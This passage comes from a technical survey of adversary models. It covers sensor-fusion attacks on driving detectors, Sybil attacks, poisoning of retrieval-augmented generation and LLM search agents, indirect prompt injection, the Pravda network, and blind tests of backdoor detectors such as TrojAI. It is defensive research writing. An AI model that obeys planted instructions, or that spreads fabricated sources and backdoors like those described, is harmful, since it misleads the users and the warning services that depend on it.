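A system that is harder to fool than a single sensor can still be vulnerable. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, a well-known detector that combines sensors, by altering only its camera images. They knew the model's parameters and tailored the changes to each image. AVOD then failed to detect 94% of the 10,920 vehicles it had detected before. A single printed-style patch, designed to work on any vehicle, succeeded 64% of the time. A patch of random noise in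 the same places never succeeded, so tests with dirt or random damage would not have revealed the problem.

AVOD relied mainly on LiDAR, and a picture of the wrong street barely affected it. When each of 600 images was paired with the LiDAR data of every scene in the sample, AVOD still correctly identified 91% of the objects in the LiDAR data. This makes it more surprising that an image designed to mislead the detector could override the LiDAR.

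Cheng and colleagues extended the camera-only attack to six newer detectors. Again with full knowledge of the model, they first found which parts of an image each detector was sensitive to, then designed printable patches. A 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres ahead of a stationary car, reduced one detector's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553. It had almost no effect on the other four.

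The difference seems to come from the part of the network that processes images. In the two vulnerable detectors, this part relates distant areas of an image to one another, so a patch on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. In at least three of the resistant detectors, it works mostly on small areas of the image. When the researchers replaced this part in one of the vulnerable detectors with the more local kind, the detector's sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

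A one-metre patch on the back of the target vehicle defeated every detector. The average confidence score for that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. A camera-only detector did slightly worse, with its score falling from 0.955 to 0.095, so LiDAR still gave a little protection.

Adding a camera can therefore expose a detector to attack for little gain in accuracy. The detector whose performance fell most under the road patch attack had scored 0.679 on a standard benchmark with both sensors and 0.649 with LiDAR alone. The camera raised its score by 0.03 but made it vulnerable to an attack that requires only a printer. However, the road patch stopped working at about 10 metres, and the attack targeted networks that mix features from both sensors. Cheng and colleagues note that publicly available driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo instead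 ran a separate detector for each sensor and combined the results. A camera attack on such a system corrupts only the camera detector's result, and the harm depends on how much weight the system gives that result.

### Cameras and radar

Radar works in darkness and fog, so it might compensate for a damaged image. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on recorded street scenes. The black-box attacker corrupts only one kind of sensor at a time and seeks any loss of performance rather than a particular mistake.

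The researchers tried eight ways of distorting the front camera's images, including several kinds of blur and the effect of an extra lens. They also changed the radar data in three ways, by falsifying distances, adding ghost points or deleting real ones. They scored the two models that detect objects by mean average precision (mAP), among other measures, and the three that estimate distances mainly by average error. The table shows how these scores changed under some of the attacks.

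| Model and measure | Mildest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | 70% of radar points deleted | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, mAP | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN, mAP | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA, distance error | +37% to +48% | +116% to +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN, distance error | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

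(For RC-PDA, the paper gives two sets of camera results.)

Blurring an image and deleting radar points are hard to compare, but a model whose performance barely changes after losing 70% of its radar data wasn't using that data much. Adding 10% ghost points slightly raised the scores of both object detectors.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' design. Images supply dense information, while radar supplies a few scattered points. The object detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only radar points that match one of them. This removes many false points, but the radar may then be unable to restore a pedestrian missing from the blurred image. The models resist radar attacks largely because they give radar little influence, which also prevents it from making up for a bad image.

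None of these attacks was designed to exploit a particular model, so the losses are probably much smaller than they would be in the worst case. An attacker who placed ghost points where the image already suggested an object might get more of them past the filter. The study also excluded simultaneous attacks on both sensors, and attacks on the software or communication links.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems measure how far the camera and radar disagree and give less weight to the unreliable one. But as in the three-instrument example, disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. They propose comparing each sensor with a prediction based on earlier data, which is similar to Fawzi and colleagues' use of known dynamics. They did not test the idea, and an attacker who changes the data slowly enough might be able to shift the prediction as well.

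### Attacks on several sensors at once

If a system checks whether its sensors agree, an attacker can try to make them agree on something false. Researchers have rarely studied this. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, published between 2019 and 2025. Only a few examined attacks on the combination of sensors, and testing under real conditions was limited.

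Some of these attacks use one physical object. Khan and colleagues describe research in which an object interfered with the camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously and so got past checks that rely on redundancy. Others exploit what one sensor measures poorly. A single camera judges direction well but distance poorly, so in a frustum attack, the attacker falsifies only the LiDAR data, in a way that remains consistent with the camera image. This resembles Liu and colleagues' attack on power grids, which also falsifies data in a way the check can't detect.

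An attacker can also use two devices together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) considers an attacker beside the road who projects an infrared pattern for the camera and sends false signals to the LiDAR, so that both register a car or pedestrian that isn't there. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's parameters, but must have a line of sight to both sensors, estimate how they are aligned, and deliver both signals within the same processing cycle of about a tenth of a second. The targeted car's movement makes this harder because the attacker has to keep adjusting the aim.

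The researchers simulated what the sensors would record if the attack worked. They inserted copies of real cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The detector accepted the inserted objects as real in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

This figure is a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed, because the simulation assumed that both devices worked perfectly. It also does not show how much the camera part contributed. The detector was based on PointPillars, a network designed for LiDAR alone, which might accept many of the false objects even without the image. The experiment does show that a detector is unlikely to reject false data that look like real data from both sensors.

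None of these experiments tested an attack on a moving car. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They printed their road patch, photographed three volunteers near it with a smartphone on a tripod, and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded scenes without changing the LiDAR data. The patch reduced the average confidence score for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. This is good evidence that the patch still works when printed and photographed in daylight, but not that a car would have hit anyone, since a car also tracks objects over time and may have other ways to stop.

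### Do sensors fail independently?

Redundancy works best when sensors fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given sensor through its own weaknesses, and a 0.1% chance of taking over all the sensors through a weakness they share. With two sensors, the chance of controlling both is about 0.11%. With three, the chance of controlling all of them is about 0.10%, so the third sensor adds almost no protection unless the operator also addresses the shared weakness.

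Sensors that work on different principles may still depend on the same physical object. Suppose a river station has a pressure sensor and an ultrasonic sensor from different manufacturers, both installed in one pipe that shelters them from waves. If someone blocks the pipe's intake during a flood, both sensors will correctly measure the water trapped inside. Their readings will agree, and no cryptographic signature or residual check on those two readings will reveal the problem, though a camera pointed at the open river might.

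An attacker who can tamper with a shared clock may not have to falsify any measurement. A false time signal could make a car's system pair a LiDAR scan with an image taken a tenth of a second later. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it moves 2 metres in that time, so two accurate sensors will place the same parked vehicle 2 metres apart. The system might then discard a real obstacle because the two positions don't match.

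False positioning signals can mislead a car without making its sensors disagree. If a car's satellite position is 3 metres off, its camera and LiDAR will still agree on how far away a pedestrian is, but the car may be wrong about which lane it is in. Cars also carry inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. But position estimates from these sensors drift, so the software regularly corrects them with satellite positions. If an attacker changes the false position slowly, the software might accept the error as one of these corrections.

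Shared software may be the hardest dependency to notice. Twelve gauges from three manufacturers can still send their readings through one supervisory program, so an attacker who controls that program can falsify all twelve readings. Fawzi and colleagues cite the Stuxnet virus, which targeted a Siemens supervisory system used in many industrial processes. A car's camera and LiDAR likewise depend on one calibration file to match LiDAR points to camera pixels. Sensors can also share a dependency through training data. Camera-radar models that estimate distance typically learned from LiDAR measurements, so false LiDAR data in the training set could affect how they interpret both camera and radar input.

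An adversary model should therefore treat sensors that share a weakness as one source. If the flood service's twelve gauges all measure the same level but share four radio networks, as in the earlier specification, Fawzi and colleagues' condition applies to networks rather than gauges. The service can correct for one compromised network but not for two. Adding gauges to the same four networks wouldn't change this, but spreading the existing twelve over five networks would let the service correct for two, provided that it gave each network one vote.

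## Fabricated sources and retrieved documents

A fabricated source is one that an adversary creates or controls and that passes as independent and honest. The flood service can give each radio network one vote because the number of networks is known, but the number of people behind the websites its search tool finds is not. Five local news sites may all have the same owner, and an adversary who can't break into an honest newspaper can set up a new one.

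### One party with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why such sources are hard to keep out. It considers networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another. These networks give the same job to several computers in case some are run dishonestly, which helps only if the computers belong to different parties. But a computer can recognize the others only by identities such as cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate any number of keys. Forging multiple identities is called a Sybil attack.

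If no trusted authority certifies identities, a computer can either test newcomers itself or rely on identities that it has already accepted. Douceur proved that both methods have limits:

- **Testing:** Each newcomer has to do something costly, such as solve a mathematical puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same hardware and pass as any number.
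- **Vouching:** If a newcomer needs q accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who has q identities can admit as many more as it wants.

Suppose the flood service let volunteers register river gauges online, and each registration required the volunteer's computer to solve a one-minute puzzle. An attacker with one laptop could register 1,440 imaginary gauges a day. If three existing volunteers had to vouch for each new gauge instead, three dishonest volunteers could register just as many without solving any puzzles.

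Fabricated sources are a problem for any guarantee that depends on the corrupted fraction α, because the adversary can add to the total number of sources. The filter for the agencies' archives, for example, needs more than half of the sources to be honest. Douceur estimates that if each dishonest party can present g identities, a system that tolerates a faulty fraction φ of identities tolerates only φ/g of the real parties, which is 5% when φ is 50% and g is 10. The estimate is cautious, because false identities also increase the total. If every dishonest party has ten identities and every honest party has one, the dishonest parties hold half of the identities when they make up 1 in 11 of the real parties, or about 9%. If g has no limit, a single attacker can defeat the guarantee.

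The ten agencies don't pose this problem because the service can get a list of them from the government. Douceur warns that many systems depend on an authority without making this explicit, for instance when they identify computers by internet addresses that a central body hands out. Web addresses also have a central authority, but it only ensures that no two sites have the same name, not that they have different owners.

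The main remaining obstacle is the cost of writing, which has fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues put the price of text from smaller versions of leading language models at under $1 per million tokens. A hundred news stories of 500 words each would probably cost well under a dollar.

### How retrieval magnifies a few documents

A search tool can bring a fabricated website to a language model even if no person ever reads the site. A typical tool turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each text by its similarity to the question and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model.

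Suppose the tool searches a million news reports and returns ten, six of which are fabricated reports about tonight's river level. Those six are 0.0006% of the collection but 60% of the evidence the model reads. If the tool had picked ten reports at random, the chance of getting even one of the six would have been about 0.006%.

The attacker's share of the whole collection is therefore a poor measure of the risk. The six reports compete only with honest reports on the same question, much as a backdoor in training data competes only with documents that contain the trigger. Adding ten good reports about the river might protect the service even though adding a million about football wouldn't.

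Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured this effect on three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection they chose 100 factual questions, picked a false answer to each, and planted five texts supporting it. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the search tool or the language model. Each planted text had to rank among the texts most similar to the question and lead a model that read it alone to give the false answer.

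The system retrieved five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three collections, and GPT-4 to 97%, 93% and 92%. Both models are now long out of date.

These figures show the weakness of the search step more than the gullibility of the models. Since the attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved, planted texts made up 96% of what the model read in the first collection, and it had almost nothing to compare them with. A weaker version of the attack is more informative. When the researchers didn't tailor the texts to the search tool, these made up only 48% of the retrieved texts in the first collection and 36% in the third. PaLM 2 still gave the false answer 69% and 57% of the time. (These are averages, so for some questions the planted texts may have filled all five places, and for others none.)

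Later attacks needed fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

### Search agents in 2026

Newer search agents send several queries, choose which pages to open, and can look for confirmation before they answer, instead of just reading the top five texts. This should help against fabricated sources, but experiments from 2026 suggest that it often isn't enough.

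For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs containing 15,476 articles about invented events that no model could know from training. When they put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It could have kept searching, and nearly all the other articles were still available, but it used its tools about 6.6 times per question, compared with 6.5 without the attack. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small and covered only one of the four webs.

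On familiar topics, a model can use what it learned in training to reject a false article. A flood service can't rely on this, because tonight's river level isn't in any model's training data.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long research reports. They combined two open-source agents with three language models and gave them 100 tasks. With no planted document, none of the reports reached the researchers' chosen false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% reached it, and adding more made little difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one planted document and 54% after three. The researchers had to supply Gemini's planted documents as local files rather than search results, which may have led it to give them more weight.

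All three language models had judged every one of these documents misleading when asked to check it, because the researchers had revised or dropped any that passed. The same models could therefore recognise a false document in isolation and still rely on it during a research task. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they encountered the document before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they encountered it just before writing. Further research apparently gave them a chance to replace the false evidence.

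Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared ways of faking evidence. They gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten search results. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service.

| What the attacker fakes | Results replaced | Success, average of 13 models | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
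|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| The short summary shown with a search result | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source that looks like an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem independent and agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An institution, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

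Across all six attacks, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one fabricated source to 55% with two and 77% with three when the sources looked different. Repeating the same source had almost no effect. The model seems to have relied on the number of different-looking sources without checking whether they were independent.

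Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents, by contrast, hardly responded to extra documents. The tasks may explain the difference. Getting an agent to recommend an unknown product over familiar ones is probably harder than getting it to include an uncontested claim in a long report.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages had already reached the search results, so their figures overstate what an attacker could expect on the open web. But an attacker may not need a new website to reach those results, because a few extra accounts on a platform where users write the content can serve as a fabricated source. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that 17–23% of the web addresses retrieved by three open-source research agents were on such platforms, which also accounted for 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems.

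### Better packaging for the same falsehood

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, kept the false claims the same and changed only how convincing they looked. They mixed 770 fabricated pages about invented brands, about 1% of the total, with 72,039 real web pages. In the simplest version, a personal or community post just asserted the claim. In the second, the claim appeared in a buying guide or ranking. The third added ratings, certificates and test reports.

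When shown an invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it in 29.7% of cases in the simplest version, 38.6% in the second and 51.6% in the third. Most of the ten agents were also worse at recognising bad evidence in the third version, though some recommended invented brands about equally often in all three. Kimi K3, for example, did so in 37.5%, 32.3% and 35.9% of cases.

Warning the agents about manipulation in the prompt helped every model on average, and reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate of recommending invented brands in the third version to 33.3%. With the warning, agents found new evidence from an independent source in about 17% of cases, up from 2%. They found it equally often in all three versions, but still recommended invented brands more often in the third (38.6%) than in the first (28.6%). More checking was not enough by itself, because agents changed fewer conclusions after checking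 when the false evidence looked better.

A model that is suspicious enough to reject fabricated sources may also reject real ones. Chen and colleagues asked agents to recommend add-ons for AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the 18 fabricated add-ons, but in 8 of 10 tests without any attack, it also rejected a real assistant, OpenClaw, or its add-ons. A drafting model this suspicious might dismiss the first true report of an event such as a dam burst. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the 18 fabricated add-ons, although only 0.8% of the earlier attacks had succeeded against it. It had searched little in those earlier tests, so it may have relied on its knowledge of established products, which doesn't help it judge new software.

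### False claims and planted instructions

All of these attacks except the hidden instruction work by misleading a reader. A false story about a falling river could deceive a duty officer as easily as a language model. In an indirect prompt injection, the planted text instead gives the AI system an instruction, which it may carry out as if the user had given it. A false claim can spoil the draft warning, but an instruction might make an agent send it to the wrong people or reveal private data.

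Planted instructions did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because developers train models to ignore them. But the tests measured only recommendations, and one successful attack on an agent that can send messages or run programs may do far more damage than a bad recommendation.

The two attacks also need different defences. More honest evidence can outweigh a false claim, because the agent weighs the claim against the other documents. An instruction can work without being more believable than those documents, so an agent that has read nine honest reports may still obey an instruction in the tenth. Operators can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do after it reads text from untrusted sources, for instance by letting it draft warnings but not send them.

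### The Pravda network

The best-known real case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites look independent but mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. An operator who counted web addresses would mistake this one source for about 150.

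NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*. UNITED24 Media reports that eight of the ten chatbots cited sources and that seven of those cited Pravda articles.

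NewsGuard's 33% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary use, because NewsGuard chose claims that Pravda had promoted. It also doesn't show that Pravda caused the answers, since the same claims appeared in the outlets that Pravda copies. Citations to Pravda pages are better evidence, because they suggest that the chatbot had found those pages, but some chatbots cited them while debunking them.

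Influencing AI seems to have been a goal. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the American Sunlight Project had earlier warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. This would be a form of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text to shape what language models learn or retrieve.

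The Pravda network can also gain credibility when honest sites link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's pages among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the notes X users add to misleading posts.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report little evidence of grooming in a small chatbot audit that they call preliminary and narrow. They argue instead that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites mostly because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. On these topics, a chatbot uses whatever it can find. The main remedy, on this view, is to publish more trustworthy material on neglected topics.

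The retrieval calculation suggests that both sides may be partly right. If six fabricated reports match a question and only four honest ones do, a tool that returns ten texts will return all six. If 200 honest reports match, the fabricated ones have to outrank nearly all of them to be returned. A data void, meaning a shortage of honest reports on a topic, explains why an attack works but doesn't rule one out. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a concern that hostile states deliberately target data voids.

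Better tests could separate the explanations. NewsGuard describes Pravda as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy says Pravda's articles end up in training data. If the chatbots still repeated the claims with web search switched off, training data would be the more likely route. If they stopped repeating a claim after a reliable outlet covered it, that would support the data-void explanation. For now, there is good evidence that chatbots have found and cited Pravda pages, but only weak evidence that the network has changed the models themselves.

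### An invented fitness tracker

Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

Because the product didn't exist, the chatbots can only have learned of it from the planted pages. The case also shows that deliberate targeting and data voids can occur together, since no honest source had written about Apollo-9. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the programme is unlikely to have featured a failed one. DuckDuckGo's rabies story may be a similar case.

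### Agreement and copying

The consensus check in the NSA guidance is meant for training data, but it could also apply to retrieval. The flood service would then accept a report only if at least five sites confirmed it. This assumes that faking five sites costs more than the attack is worth, but Pravda has 150 sites, and Chen and colleagues' most successful attacks worked by imitating agreement. The rule would also reject true stories that only one local newspaper had covered, and such stories are common in the first hour of a flood.

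A better rule would count only independent sites, so the service would have to work out which sites copy from others. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed a way to do this in 2009. Their method treats shared mistakes as stronger evidence of copying than shared truths, because two careful newspapers will often agree when both are right but are unlikely to make the same mistake separately.

Suppose each of two sites is right about 90% of facts, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong versions. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong version 0.1 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.1% of the time. If one copies everything from the other, they share a wrong version 10% of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 100, while one shared correct fact multiplies them by only 1.1 (90% against 81%). If the service initially puts the probability of copying at 1%,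 one shared mistake raises it to about 50% and two raise it to 99%.

This method fails if the fabricated sites share no other mistakes. An attacker can publish accurate river news on them for a year before publishing one false report. If both sites are right 99.9% of the time, a hundred accurate reports in common raise the odds of copying by only about 10%, and the service won't know that the one shared lie is a mistake until it is too late. Honest sites can also look like copies when they all use the same faulty press release.

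Comparing the wording is simpler. The NSA guidance suggests several ways to find near-duplicates, documents that differ only in details such as formatting or abbreviations. Removing these might reduce much of Pravda's output to a few originals, because the network republishes other people's text. But a language model can write the same false claim in five different styles. In Chen and colleagues' tests, repeating one source barely strengthened the attack, so removing duplicates would mainly stop the version that was already ineffective.

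### Proof of origin

Content credentials are cryptographically protected records, attached to a file, that can show who made the file and how it was edited. The NSA cautions in its guidance that they don't establish whether the content is true. A false story from a fabricated newspaper can carry a valid signature, which proves only that the newspaper published it.

Credentials could still help against Sybil attacks if whoever issued them checked that each publisher was a separate organisation. The issuer would then be the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary. This defence fails if the issuer gives credentials to anyone who asks, or if an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account. Most honest publishers would also have to take part, since otherwise the service would have to discard good reports that lack credentials. Zhang and colleagues observe that provenance systems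 depend on institutions coordinating in a way they don't yet.

### One answer per document

A system can limit each document's influence instead of judging the sources. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the language model answer the question from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, in the simplest form by giving each document one vote.

Suppose the flood service retrieves ten reports and asks whether the river has reached the bridge. Each report yields a separate answer, which counts as one vote. If three reports are fabricated, they can account for at most three votes, however persuasive they are, because even a planted instruction can affect only the answer from its own report. This allows a certified guarantee that the right answer wins whenever it leads by enough votes.

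However, honest documents often don't address the question. If three of ten reports are fabricated and four of the seven honest ones mention the bridge, the correct answer wins by four votes to three. If four are fabricated and three of the six honest ones mention it, the false answer wins by the same margin. If six are fabricated, the false answer wins even when every honest report mentions the bridge. Voting therefore also fails in a data void.

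Reading each document in isolation also prevents the model from combining facts across documents. Shah and Ozgur designed questions that no single article could fully answer, so a system that read each article alone would have had trouble with them even without an attack. When an agent searches repeatedly, a false answer in an early round can influence the next query and change which documents count in later votes.

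ReliabilityRAG, a successor from 2025, favours higher-ranked search results when documents contradict one another. This helps only if attackers find it harder to rank highly than to appear in the results at all. Giving one vote to each owner rather than each document would be fairer, but the service would need to know who owns each site, which is the problem Douceur described.

In the flood service's specification, the attacker is an outside publisher with up to five websites. If the search tool returns ten pages and five come from the attacker's sites, the attacker has half the votes. Retrieving thirty pages would help only if enough honest sites had published pages about the river that night.

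The service could instead limit what news reports can change. A report might prompt the model to recommend a warning or ask the duty officer to call someone near the bridge, but no number of reports could cancel a warning that the gauges and the forecast supported. The outside publisher could still cause false alarms.

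## How adversary models are tested

The flood service's specification defines what the gauge tamperer, the dishonest agency and the outside publisher can do, but it doesn't show how well the service would withstand their attacks. To find out, its operators have to attack a copy of the service or prove that no attack within those limits can succeed.

### One test from start to finish

A good test has five steps:

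1. Fix the adversary model, including the condition for winning, before running anything. Otherwise testers may be tempted to weaken the adversary whenever an attack succeeds.
2. Build the strongest attacks that the model permits, plus a baseline that corrupts the same amount of data at random.
3. Measure how the system performs without an attack, how often the attacks succeed, and what they cost in devices, documents, queries or money.
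4. Repeat with smaller and larger budgets.
5. Give an attacker the full design of the defence and start again from step 2.

In the gauge tamperer example, the river is 4.2 metres above normal, and honest gauges have normally distributed errors of about 10 cm. The tamperer wins if the combined reading falls below 4 metres. In the attack, the tamperer makes the gauges with the highest readings report 0 instead. In the baseline, randomly chosen gauges report random levels between 0 and 10 metres.

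| Corrupted gauges out of 12 | Mean, random values | Mean, attack | Median, random values | Median, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 100% | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 6 | 16% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

Testers who tried only random values would conclude that the median is almost safe with six corrupted gauges, but an attacker who controls six always defeats it. Random values are still a useful baseline because they show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices. Random faults defeat the mean about one time in six, so the mean would be a poor rule even if nobody attacked. If a designed attack does no better than random values, either the system is fragile to any corruption or the attack is weak.

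Varying the number of gauges the tamperer controls shows how close the service is to failing. A tamperer with three gauges almost never succeeds against the median, but one with six always does.

The last step matters most when the defence has a filter. If five gauges report 0, the service's 30 cm filter removes them all and the average of the rest falls by only about 6 cm, so the filter would pass a test that used only this attack. If the same five report 29 cm below the median, the filter keeps them and the result falls by about 21 cm on average, enough for the attacker to win roughly half the time.

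Testers often combine their measurements into one score, which can hide how much a defence reduces accuracy. In the US government's TrojAI programme on backdoored models, Reese and colleagues scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of ordinary accuracy kept. A repair that cuts an attack's success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that removes 81% of the attack without reducing accuracy gets the same score, though a flood service might strongly prefer one of the two.

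### Settings that change the result

Early poisoning studies were hard to compare because each used its own models, datasets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran many of the attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the set-up. Some attacks had been tested on models trained without the random flips and crops that developers routinely apply to images. Adding these greatly reduced the attacks' success, as did switching to a more common training algorithm. The results are now dated, and later experiments on language models found attacks that work under ordinary training. But the 2021 study shows that a seemingly unimportant test setting can make an attack look dangerous.

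Weak tests can also make defences look stronger than they are. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences against adversarial inputs. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. Attacks designed to get around this obstacle broke six of the seven completely and one partially, without giving the attacker more power than the defences' designers had allowed.

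How testers plant a backdoor can affect whether a detector finds it. In one TrojAI experiment, Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers called linear probes to recognise from a language model's internal activity that a backdoor was about to act. They scored the probes by ROC-AUC, the chance that a case with the backdoor active gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. An ROC-AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger in the training text, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point, so an attacker would presumably choose the second method.

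### Blind tests of backdoor detectors

TrojAI is the largest effort so far to test backdoor detectors blind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from reading traffic signs to answering questions. The largest had 9 billion parameters. Research teams developed their detectors on some labelled models, then submitted the software. NIST ran it on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet, so the teams could not inspect those models or adjust their methods by hand.

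Testing on hidden models exposed detectors that had mostly memorised their training examples. In one round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the models the team had been given but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the familiar models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass.

NIST ran backdoor detectors from three rounds of image tests on models from the other rounds. Many detectors that had done well on hidden models in their own round did badly on models from the others, although some of one team's later detectors generalised better. The backdoors in all three rounds made image classifiers give wrong labels, so the rounds probably differed from one another much less than a test differs from a real attack.

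NIST's selection of models also made the test easier. In the round on pretrained language models, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 test models. Reese and colleagues then tried them on 12 rejected models whose backdoors worked less often, and in the worst case the score fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

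Twelve models are too few to show how common the problem is. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an adversary model that requires near-certain success excludes this attacker.

Detectors also flagged some clean models that consistently made a certain mistake or reacted to a harmless pattern as if it were a trigger. To reduce these false alarms, NIST tried to use only accurate models that resisted adversarial inputs. This was sensible for a study of backdoors, but an operator who scans ordinary models should expect more false alarms than the teams had. Few of the tested backdoors were designed to evade the detectors, and Reese and colleagues list such attacks among the subjects for future research.

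### Attackers who know the filter

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter for image-text data both with and without an adaptive attacker. The filter removes suspicious examples before training. It assumes that a small amount of poison can change a large model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction, which may leave traces even when each example looks harmless. For example, a phrase might recur under pictures with little in common. The filter ranks examples by six measures of such traces, identifies those near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

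Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best earlier filter. Li and colleagues also compared the filter with an appropriate baseline, discarding the same number of examples at random. The BadCLIP++ backdoor attack still worked 88.8% of the time after random removal, compared with 4.2% after filtering. The benefit therefore came from which examples the filter removed, not from training on less data.

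The share of poisoned examples a filter removes can be a misleading measure of how well it protects a model. The filter caught 91% of the poisoned examples in another attack, ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. The examples it missed were enough for the attack to work, which testers discovered only by training a model on the filtered data.

Li and colleagues then let attackers who knew the whole method redesign three of the attacks. The attackers could alter the poisoned pictures, vary the wording of the text, or both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

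| Attack | Poison removed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, pictures altered and four wordings | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, pictures altered and four wordings | 80% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
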